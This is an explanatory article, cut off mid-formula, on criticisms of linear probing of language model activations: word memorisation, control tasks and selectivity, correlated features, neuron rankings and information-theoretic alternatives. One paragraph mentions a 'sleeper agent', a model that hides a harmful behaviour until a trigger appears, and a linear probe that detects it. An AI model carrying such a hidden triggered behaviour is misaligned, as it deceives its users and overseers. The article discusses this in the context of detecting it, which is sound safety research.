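# Criticisms of linear probing in NLP: memorisation, correlated features and neuron rankings

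## What is a linear probe, and what is its accuracy taken to show?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input. In natural language processing (NLP), the network is usually a language model and the property is often linguistic, such as a word's part of speech or the tense of a verb. If the probe predicts the property accurately, researchers commonly conclude that the model represents it. The technique dates from the mid-2010s, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, still counts probes "among the most widely used tools" for this kind of analysis. Researchers now also probe for properties other than grammar, and *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*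 (2026) lists probes for the truth of a statement and for coordinates in space and time.

### Representations, neurons and words

BERT, a language model from 2018, makes a convenient example. Its smaller version has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, and according to *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced it, each layer has a width of 768. This means that when BERT processes a sentence, every layer computes a list of 768 numbers for each word. That list is the word's representation at that layer, and each of the 768 positions in it is a neuron. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the term in the same way, for the output of a single dimension. "Neuron 217 at layer 7" is therefore one number, which changes from word to word. (BERT splits some words into pieces and computes a vector for each piece. Antverg and Belinkov (2021),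 in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, average the pieces, so that each word has one vector per layer.)

"Word" can mean a token, which is a single occurrence, or a type, which is a distinct word in the vocabulary. The sentence "People who fish eat fish" has five tokens but only four types, because "fish" appears twice, first as a verb and then as a noun. Older word vectors such as GloVe store one vector per type, so both occurrences get the same vector and no classifier could tell them apart from the vector alone. BERT computes each vector from the whole sentence, so its two vectors for "fish" differ, and a probe may be able to separate the verb from the noun.

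### The classifier

To build a part-of-speech probe, a researcher runs the model over text that already has part-of-speech tags, stores one layer's vector for every word token, and trains a classifier on the pairs of vector and tag. The language model stays frozen throughout, so training changes only the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear version as

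softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the word's vector, A is a table of weights with one row for each tag, and b holds one constant for each tag. The row for "noun" multiplies each neuron by a weight and adds up the results, and the constant for "noun" completes the score. The softmax function then exponentiates all the scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts A and b so that the correct tags get high probability. Finally, the researcher runs the probe on held-out text, which played no part in training, and counts how often the most probable tag is the right one.

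Hewitt and Liang worked with the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe for those tags on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors would have 45 × 768 = 34,560 weights, plus 45 constants.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) probe puts one or more hidden layers between the vector and the tags. With one hidden layer, the formula becomes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), leaving out the constants, where g replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe learn rules that no weighted sum can express. Suppose a property holds exactly when one of two neurons is high and the other is low. A linear probe can't capture this, because the weight it gives the first neuron has to be the same whatever the second neuron's value. An MLP probe can use one hidden unit for each case and add their outputs. With 1,000 hidden units, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments,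 an MLP probe on BERT's vectors would have about 814,000 parameters, more than twenty times as many as the linear probe.

### Where the method came from

In 2015, Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Three groups independently extended the idea in 2016, including Shi, Padhi and Knight, who applied it to the hidden states of a machine translation system to find out how much syntax the system had learned without having it built in. Another group, Alain and Bengio, studied image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and introduced the term "probe". They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without disturbing what they measure.

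The third group, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), studied vectors for whole sentences in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, and their small experiment shows why the method caught on. They trained logistic regression, a linear probe, on 1,000 sentences and tested it on 500. When the task was to detect whether the word "school" appeared in the sentence, the probe scored 100% on all three kinds of sentence vector. They then asked whether the school was doing the action or undergoing it. The probe scored about 48%, which is chance, on the two kinds of vector that average the vectors of the words. It scored 91% on Skip-Thought vectors, which come from a network that processes the words in order. Averaging throws away the word order that distinguishes the two roles, so one would hope to see the probe fail on the averaged vectors.

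*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to neuroscience, where researchers had for years trained linear classifiers on brain scans. Each measured point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers who study a language model have an easier task because they can record every activation exactly.

### Two inferences

Researchers mainly take high probe accuracy to mean that a representation encodes the property being predicted. For example, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, write that if a classifier can predict verb tense from a model's vectors, the model is "storing readable tense information" in them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, found that other researchers took good probe performance as a sign of the "quality" of a representation,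 or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms. Some also took low accuracy to mean that the property is absent, which is a less reliable inference because the probe may be too weak to detect it.

A linear probe's accuracy is better read as a measure of how accessible a property is than of how much information about it exists. Alain and Bengio put linear probes into ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The information about the image could not have grown, because the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that a later layer can't contain more information about the input than the earlier layer it was computed from. Instead, the layers rearranged the information so that a weighted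 sum could use it more easily. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) distinguishes probes from ordinary classifiers on this basis, since high performance is the goal of an ordinary classifier, while for a probe it is a means of estimating how easy the property is to decode.

Researchers also use a probe's weights to infer which neurons carry a property. If the row of A for "past tense" has a weight of 4 on one neuron and 0.02 on another, they may conclude that the first neuron carries tense and the second doesn't. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) made this inference systematic in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, sorting neurons by the absolute size of their weights and treating those at the top as the important ones for the property.

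Both inferences are about what the activations contain. Probe accuracy does not show whether the model uses that information to produce its output.

The wish to draw these inferences also explains why researchers prefer linear probes. Dalvi and colleagues chose a linear model because they could read its weights directly, which an MLP's hidden layer makes much harder. Alain and Bengio pointed out that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, adds that simple probes need little enough compute to be run on a large model's many components. Conneau and colleagues, however, built training sets of 100,000 sentences per task so that they could train larger, non-linear probes, in case the vectors encode some properties non-linearly. For part of speech, at least, the choice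 hardly affects accuracy. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% and their MLP probe 97.3%.

### Why accuracy needs a comparison

Is 97.2% a lot? Belinkov poses the same question about an invented score of 87.8, and the number alone can't answer it.

The crudest comparison is the majority-class baseline, the score from always guessing the most common label. Conneau and colleagues balanced their tense task between past and present, so this baseline is 50%. But a classifier given only the sentence's length scored 56.5%, and one given only simple statistics about which words occur scored 77.7%. They put the highest realistic score at about 85%, because the automatic tools that produced the labels make mistakes. A probe that scored 80% would therefore be 30 points above the majority-class baseline but only 2.3 points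 above the classifier that used word statistics.

For word-level properties, a tougher version of the majority baseline guesses each word type's most frequent tag. Dalvi and colleagues reported this baseline alongside their probes' results. For French parts of speech, it scored 92.8%, while the probe scored 93.2% on a translation model's activations and 92.4% on a language model's. For French morphology, the translation model's probe scored 88.0%, below the baseline's 89.5%. The probe had a larger advantage on English semantic tags, where the same kind of probe scored 90.1% and the baseline 84.2%. The French results are weak evidence that the models have grammatical knowledge, though I would not call them evidence that the models lack it.

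Another comparison trains the same kind of probe on a random encoder, a network with the model's architecture but untrained weights. Random weights still mix the input words into the activations in a consistent way, so a classifier can use the traces those words leave. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained MLP probes on an untrained LSTM, a type of recurrent network. With all the labelled data available, these came within 3 percentage points of the probes on their best trained model for part of speech, and within 8 points on a finer-grained grammatical task with 1,327 possible tags. Hewitt and Liang found much the same with linear probes, which reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, against 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% on its second. Most of the first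 layer's accuracy was therefore achievable without the network learning anything about context.

Hewitt and Liang point out that when a representation is lossless, meaning that it preserves everything in the sentence, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples. Such a probe could recover the original words from the vectors and then work out the parts of speech itself, as a tagger trained on raw text does. Its high accuracy would show nothing about what the language model had done with the sentence. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum makes this harder, but with 34,560 weights it may still learn part of the task itself.

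### Three objections

Ettinger and colleagues saw part of the trouble coming in 2016, when they warned that test sentences should contain no consistently correlated cues and that memorising phrases should not be enough to solve the task. The later criticism of linear probes comes down to three objections:

- A probe can memorise which label goes with which word type, a capacity that Hewitt and Liang measure with control tasks, where the labels are random.
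- A probe can predict the intended property from a different one that happens to correlate with it, as word frequency does with part of speech in an example from Barez and colleagues.
- When researchers judge a neuron ranking by a probe's accuracy on the top-ranked neurons, Antverg and Belinkov argue, the result mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier.

"Ranking" in that last objection means ordering neurons, for instance all 768 in a BERT layer, by their importance for a property. Probes can also rank examples. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in its input sets off a hidden harmful behaviour. The detector gives each input a score, and its AUROC was over 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here an input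 with the trigger, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A high AUROC doesn't show that a ranking of the neurons is reliable, because when several neurons rise and fall together, a probe can spread its weight among them in many ways and still score the inputs almost identically.

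## How can a probe score well by memorising words?

Many English words have the same part of speech nearly every time they occur. If a probe can identify a word from its vector, it can learn from its training labels which tag that word usually gets, and then predict that tag whenever the word appears. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence. The tags come from human annotators, so the language model only has to supply a vector from which the word can be identified.

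Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, describes an invented language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a model that represents every word by one of two symbols, M or N. The symbols do not distinguish R from S, so a probe that receives only the symbols will confuse the two, and its errors correctly show what the representation lacks. Real vectors also carry traces of the word itself. A probe that can use those traces memorises which words are R and which are S, so its accuracy rises and the results no longer show that the representation lacks this distinction.

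Accuracy on the real task doesn't show whether a probe has memorised words, because a tag counts as correct whether the probe memorised it or read it from the representation. Hewitt and Liang therefore used the same vectors for a second task, which a probe could solve only by memorising each word's label.

### A task that only memorising can solve

In the part-of-speech version of this control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign one of the 45 tags to each word type in the vocabulary. They then relabel the corpus, giving every token the tag of its type, regardless of the sentence. They train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels, and test it on held-out text relabelled with the same assignments.

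The draws follow the frequencies of the real tags. If a tenth of the tokens in the corpus are singular nouns, each word type has a one-in-ten chance of drawing "singular noun". This keeps the mix of labels similar in the two tasks, although Hewitt and Liang note that the exact distribution isn't crucial.

Take the sentence "cats chase dogs", and suppose that "cats" draws preposition, "chase" draws adjective and "dogs" draws determiner:

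| | cats | chase | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | plural noun | verb | plural noun |
| Control tag | preposition | adjective | determiner |

In "dogs chase cats", each word keeps its control tag, so the sequence becomes determiner, adjective, preposition. In "the chase ended", the real tag of "chase" changes to singular noun, but its control tag is still adjective.

In the real task, "cats" and "dogs" share a tag. If the model's vectors for plural nouns have something in common, the probe can use one rule to tag both words and thousands of others. In the control task, the researchers assigned each word a tag at random, so the tag for "cats" doesn't help predict the tag for "dogs", and the probe has to memorise each word separately. The language model can't have learned these tags beforehand either.

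In an older test, from 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a neural network could fit random labels assigned separately to each training example. Memorising those labels doesn't help on new examples. In a control task, however, "cats" has the same false tag in the training text and the held-out text, so memorising that tag helps on the held-out text, just as it does with real parts of speech.

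Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 37 points. The control score measures how much a probe of this kind can memorise from these vectors. The probe may have memorised less than that when it learned the real tags.

### The ceiling on the control score

Even a perfect memoriser can't know the label of a word that was absent from its training data. Let p be the share of test tokens whose word type also occurs in training, and c the accuracy of guessing on the remaining tokens. The highest possible control accuracy is then

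p + (1 − p)c

For the Penn Treebank, p is high. In *TnT*, a paper on a part-of-speech tagger, Brants (2000) repeatedly trained the tagger on 90% of the corpus's newspaper text and found that on average 2.9% of the tokens in the other 10% were unknown words. With p = 0.971 and an assumed c of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.971 + 0.029 × 0.1 ≈ 0.974, or 97.4%. The assumed c hardly matters, since setting it to zero lowers the ceiling only to 97.1%. Hewitt and Liang split the corpus differently, so these figures only approximate the ceiling in their experiments.

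The estimate implies a rough range for selectivity. Good probes score about 97% on the real task, so selectivity would be near zero for a probe that memorised every word it could and about 87 points for one that could only guess on the control task.

The ceiling also depends on whether the training and test data share words. If they share none, memorised labels are useless. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models count letters, kept the two vocabularies separate and skipped control tasks.

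### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on ELMo's first layer, with 39,832 training sentences. With the default settings, the linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. The MLP probe, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% on the real tags, a gain of 0.1 points, and 92.8% on the random ones, a gain of 21.6 points, which reduced selectivity to 4.5. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real task may come from the MLP's greater flexibility, in which case it would not be evidence about ELMo.

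This comparison favours linear probes, but 71.2% is still a lot of memorising, nearly three-quarters of the estimated ceiling. Researchers often choose linear probes because they seem too simple to learn the task by themselves. Hewitt and Liang write that their simplest probes also "show a significant capacity for memorization".

A linear probe can memorise labels for hundreds of words, even though it only computes a weighted sum for each tag. Suppose for simplicity that every token of a word type has the same 768-dimensional BERT vector. The probe has 768 weights and a constant for each tag, so it can produce any chosen scores for 769 word types, and therefore give them any labels, unless their vectors happen to be affinely dependent. Accuracy is calculated over tokens, and a few hundred common words make up a large part of any English text, so memorising this many labels can account for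 much of a probe's accuracy. Real contextual vectors vary from one sentence to the next, which makes memorising harder, but restricting a probe to a weighted sum doesn't prevent it.

Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on the real task and inspected their errors by hand. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but the linear probes were much better at recognising singular proper nouns. For example, the MLPs tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular because the word is part of a company's name. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLPs combined a sign of plurality, such as the final "s", with a sign of being a proper noun, and so produced a category that the representation hadn't assigned. This fits the worry about flexible probes, but it is one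 pattern from a qualitative inspection, and the MLPs' success with adjectives could equally reflect information that ELMo does encode.

### Random attachments in dependency trees

Part-of-speech tags belong to single words, so Hewitt and Liang wanted a second test that involved sentence structure. In a dependency tree, every word except the root points to another word, called its head. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns point to "chase". The real task is to predict the position of each word's head.

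A control task can't simply draw a position for each word type, because sentences differ in length and position 12 doesn't exist in a sentence of three words. Hewitt and Liang instead drew one of three behaviours for each type, with equal probability:

- attach to itself
- attach to the first word of the sentence
- attach to the last word of the sentence

If "cats" is randomly assigned "last" and "dogs" is assigned "first", the two nouns in "cats chase dogs" point at each other. The result doesn't need to be a tree, because the scoring treats each word separately and leaves out the root.

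A probe for this task has to compare two words, so a bilinear probe takes the place of the linear probe. To score a candidate head, it multiplies every neuron in the word's vector by every neuron in the candidate's vector, weights each product, and adds up the results. It predicts the candidate with the highest score. The MLP probes take the two vectors joined end to end as input.

With default settings, the bilinear probe scored 89.0% on real heads and 82.4% on the control task, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its results table shows that this figure is for a version trained with dropout.) The MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7, so it learned random attachments slightly better than real grammar. With two hidden layers, the MLP scored 93.9% and 92.0%, a selectivity of 1.9.

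These selectivities are much lower than the linear probe's 26.0 for parts of speech, but the two tasks aren't directly comparable. Finding a word's head is harder than finding its part of speech, which lowers the score on the real task. The control task is also simpler in one respect, since a probe only has to memorise one of three behaviours for each word, rather than one of 45 tags.

On the real tasks, the MLP gained almost nothing for parts of speech, but for heads it scored 3.3 points higher than the bilinear probe, and 4.9 points higher with a second hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that ELMo encodes some information about trees in a form that a bilinear function can't extract. They accept that researchers may sometimes need an MLP for this reason, and recommend adjusting its settings to make it more selective.

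### Making a probe memorise less

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of restricting their probes. For parts of speech, the main results were:

| Probe | Setting | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | default (1,000 units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
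| MLP, one hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | default (1,000 units each) | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Shrinking the hidden layer was the most effective way to reduce memorisation in the part-of-speech MLPs. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the one-layer probe's score by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. The small drop on the real task shows that tagging needed almost none of the original probe's capacity.

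Training on only 4,000 or 400 sentences also made the part-of-speech probes more selective, but it considerably reduced the dependency probes' accuracy on the real task. The idea is that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to learn a long list of words.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was more useful for dependencies. With a decay constant of 0.1, the one-layer MLP's selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2, though its accuracy on the real task fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. But only certain constants worked, and a researcher can't tell in advance which ones. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, made little difference for parts of speech but helped the dependency MLPs.

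Dropout was the most popular way of restricting probes at the time, but it didn't reliably make them more selective. It sets a random fraction of a network's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. With the fraction shown in the table, 0.4, dropout made the linear probe more selective and both MLPs less so. Other fractions between 0.2 and 0.8 didn't consistently help the part-of-speech MLPs either.

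One likely reason is that dropout and similar methods aim to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Memorised word labels don't produce much of a gap because most test words also occur in training, so a researcher who checked only for that gap would miss the memorisation.

The evidence against dropout is weaker for the simplest probes. On dependencies, dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, while the setting that Hewitt and Liang chose by hand, which used weight decay, reached only 7.9. They write that their chosen settings beat dropout considerably in all cases, but their figures show an exception for the bilinear probe.

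The rank-10 linear probe helps to explain why MLPs memorise so well. This probe first computes ten weighted sums of the neurons, then computes its 45 tag scores from those ten numbers. An MLP with ten hidden units does the same, except that it replaces negative sums with zero before computing the scores. On vectors of BERT's width, each would have 8,130 weights, not counting constants. Yet the MLP scored 80.6% on the control task, while the rank-10 probe scored 64.0%. The MLP even memorised more than the unrestricted linear probe, which would have 34,560 weights. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise, and a control task measures this directly. Other researchers dispute whether this measurement should be used to choose between probes.

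### Which layer of ELMo knows more about grammar?

Several earlier studies found that part-of-speech probes score higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and included their random-encoder baseline, an untrained recurrent network called Proj0. The control scores below are their reported accuracies minus their reported selectivities.

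| Representation | Linear: real (%) | Linear: control (%) | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real (%) | MLP: control (%) | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained) | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang propose that the higher accuracy may have little to do with grammar. Layer 1 is closer to the input, so its vectors make the word easier to recognise, and knowing the word helps a great deal with tagging. A probe on layer 1 could therefore gain the extra 0.6 points by memorising tags for more words.

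The control scores support the first half of this explanation, since both kinds of probe memorise less from layer 2. They don't show how many correct answers on the real task came from looking words up, so layer 1 may still represent parts of speech better. Stanford NLP writes that the result "merely reopens the question".

An MLP probe is about as accurate on layer 2 (97.0%) as on Proj0, a network with random weights (97.1%), so accuracy alone doesn't show that layer 2 adds anything about parts of speech. But probes are much less able to memorise words from layer 2, where the control score is 7.3 points lower with an MLP and 10.5 points lower with a linear probe. Hewitt and Liang infer that something the network learned in training makes up for the lost word information. This assumes that a probe which can memorise less on the control task also relies less on word identity in the real task.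 That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

Zhang and Bowman had reached a similar view in 2018 with different experiments. They trained probes to recover neighbouring words from the vectors, and the probes did best on untrained networks. On parts of speech, the trained networks took a clear lead over the untrained ones when the probes had less training data, as one would expect if the untrained networks' scores depended on memorising many words.

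The layer comparison comes out differently for dependencies. With a bilinear probe, layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 (89.7% against 84.5%) and very slightly higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2). Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective with every probe, but in their figures that holds only for the MLP, where layer 2 scores 1.4 and layer 1 scores −1.0. The bilinear probe memorises less from layer 2, as before, but its accuracy on the real task drops by even more. These results give little reason to doubt that layer 1 makes heads easier to find.

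### Larger models

Linear probes can also memorise words from language models newer and larger than ELMo. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran control tasks on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In one task, the probe had to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. At the earliest point they measured in Llama, a linear probe scored 91.2% with a selectivity of only 4.1, which means that it also got 87.1% of the random labels right. Halfway through the model, its accuracy was only 6.2 points higher, at 97.4%, but its selectivity was 48.2.

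This is probably partly because newer models have wider vectors. At the earliest point, the linear probes' control accuracy was 58.6% for the smaller BERT and 59.2% for the smallest GPT-2, which both have 768 neurons per layer. It was 87.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 92.5% for Pythia 6.9B, which both have 4,096. A probe on wider vectors has more weights for each label, so higher accuracy is expected from the calculation about adjustable numbers. Width isn't the whole explanation, because OLMo 2 7B is as wide as Llama and reached only 76.9%. Still, a linear probe on a large model's early layers can memorise almost as well as Hewitt and Liang's MLPs did on ELMo.

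Li and Subramani confirmed that linear probes are usually more selective than MLPs. Halfway through the smaller BERT's layers, the linear probe's selectivity for inflection was 55.6 and the MLP's was 41.6. Exceptions included several models on Turkish and Qwen2.5 1.5B on English. At the same depth in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the MLP's selectivity was 64.7 and the linear probe's was 58.9.

Low selectivity can also come from the task itself, as in their other task, predicting a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". The dictionary form depends mostly on the word itself, so the real task is close to a lookup task. For English, linear probes' accuracy started above 80% in every model, but selectivity stayed low throughout. In Chinese, where words hardly change form, the real and control tasks are nearly identical, and the linear probe's selectivity on Qwen2.5 1.5B was within 0.3 points of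 zero at every depth reported.

Aduah and Meyer built a part-of-speech control task for six African languages and tested seven models with a small MLP of 50 hidden units. Selectivity was positive at every layer for every language except Igbo. It was low in the early layers and rose towards the middle, as it did in Llama. They conclude that their probes' performance reflects what the models have learned. Positive selectivity only partly supports this. It shows that real tags were easier to learn than random ones, but a probe could still have memorised some of the real tags. A control task also needs one label per word, so it can't be applied to the topic of a whole article and is awkward for names that span several words. For those properties they used untrained encoders and other random baselines.

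Researchers still use word-type control tasks in late 2026. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two Pythia models at 19 points during the models' training. Selectivity was negative at every point on two tasks: predicting the distance between a word and its head, and predicting the word's depth in the dependency tree. Wang and colleagues explain that the random labels were easier to learn than the real ones because both properties depend more on the sentence than on the word, whereas a linear probe can easily tell which word a vector belongs to. Selectivity on both tasks still rose steadily as the models trained. The control scores hardly changed, so the rise came from the probes getting better at the real tasks.

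## Is selectivity the right way to choose a probe?

Hewitt and Liang recommend a probe that scores high on the real task and low on the control task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue for nearly the opposite in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), recommending the most accurate probe available, however complex it is and however much it can memorise. They disagree with Hewitt and Liang about what a probe should measure. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation holds about a property, a weaker probe gives a worse estimate.

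### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues define the amount of information as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If T is a word's tag and R is its representation, then

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In their English data, H(T) is 3.61 bits.

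Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that would require the true probability of every tag given every vector. A probe provides an upper limit. For each test word, take the probability q that the probe gave to the correct tag and compute −log₂ q. This is 0 bits if the probe was certain and right, and 1 bit if it gave the correct tag a probability of one half. The average over all words is the probe's cross-entropy:

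H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones, p. It is never negative, so apart from sampling error the cross-entropy can only overstate the remaining uncertainty. It follows that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A deep MLP probe on multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits for English. The tag's entropy is 3.61 bits, so the representation holds at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the tag. If a more selective probe had a cross-entropy of 0.30 bits, its lower bound of 3.31 bits would also be true, but it would miss 0.07 bits that the MLP had found.

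Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising. Learning words is part of knowing a language, and the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising words. They add that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag.

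### Why the sentence already contains everything

This definition of information has an awkward consequence. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so by the data processing inequality they can't hold more information about the tags than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues show that they can't hold less either, provided that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context. This is a mild assumption if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, since two long lists of real numbers will almost never match exactly. Each vector then identifies its sentence, so nothing is lost:

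I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

where S is the sentence. The same argument applies to any network that gives every word in context its own vector, even one with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues accept the conclusion that a perfect probe would reveal something about language and nothing about BERT.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead conclude from the same theorem that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. An encrypted document holds as much information about its topic as the readable version, because mutual information ignores the work of decrypting it, but the readable version is more useful.

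The experiments in Pimentel and colleagues have the same problem. They compared BERT with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word type. In theory, BERT can't hold less information than fastText, because BERT's vectors identify the word. For parts of speech in English, the estimate for BERT was 0.16 bits higher. But it was higher in only five of the eleven languages they tested, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute the negative results to how hard it is to learn from limited data. So even their deep MLPs, each the best of 50 candidates, partly measured how easy the tags were to learn. They acknowledge that "ease of extraction" needs a proper definition, but leave that to others.

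### Two examples, read both ways

Pimentel and colleagues also reinterpret two results that Hewitt and Liang had used to support selectivity. One is that the MLPs mistakenly tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural more often than the linear probes did. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLPs had combined separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLPs were more accurate overall, so a researcher who relied on the selective probes would be misled more often. The difference in accuracy was only 0.1 points, which is weak evidence for that claim.

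Separating "present" from "easy to extract" resolves much of this disagreement. The linear probes' success with "Systems" shows that the vectors contain the information needed to tag it correctly, and the MLPs' success with adjectives in phrases such as "rental equipment" shows the same for those. Neither probe's failures show that information is missing. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units could reproduce the linear probe exactly, using two units for each of the 45 tag scores, so its errors on company names must come from how it was trained. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right that any probe's success is evidence that the information is present. But the linear probes' trouble with adjectives still suggests that a weighted sum can't easily make that distinction.

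The other example is that ELMo's second layer and Proj0, the untrained network, score almost the same with an MLP probe. Hewitt and Liang used the control scores to argue that the layer had still learned something about parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues see the near-tie as a reason to use a more complex probe. (They describe the baseline as ELMo's word-type vectors, but Proj0 also mixes in context.) They think the linear probe's slightly better result on ELMo shows only that the information may be more accessible there.

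A more complex probe wouldn't help, though. By their theorem, both networks hold as much information as the sentence if all their vectors are distinct, so perfect probes would also score the same on both. That leaves only accessibility to compare, and selectivity measures it indirectly. The second layer's selectivity is higher mainly because random tags are harder to memorise from it, which reflects how the layer encodes word identity.

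Hewitt and colleagues measure accessibility more directly with V-information, a quantity that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. The researcher first chooses a family of probes, V, such as all linear probes. V-information is then

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach. If the family contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. With a restricted family, processing can increase it, as decrypting a document does. The choice of family becomes a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct.

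They used this to revisit which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech. They trained one linear probe on ELMo's context-free word vector alone and another on that vector joined to a layer's vector. Both probes receive the word, so a layer doesn't score higher just for making the word easy to recognise. In an ordinary comparison against the word vector, layer 1 added 0.20 bits of information about coarse part-of-speech tags and layer 2 added 0.16. When both probes received the word, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 is still ahead, but half of its original lead came from word identity, much as Hewitt and Liang had guessed.

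### Labels as a message

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from vectors without fixing a simple probe in advance. They imagine that Alice has vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

Without a probe, each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. For 45 tags, that is about 5.5 bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe, the cost of all n labels falls to

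−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

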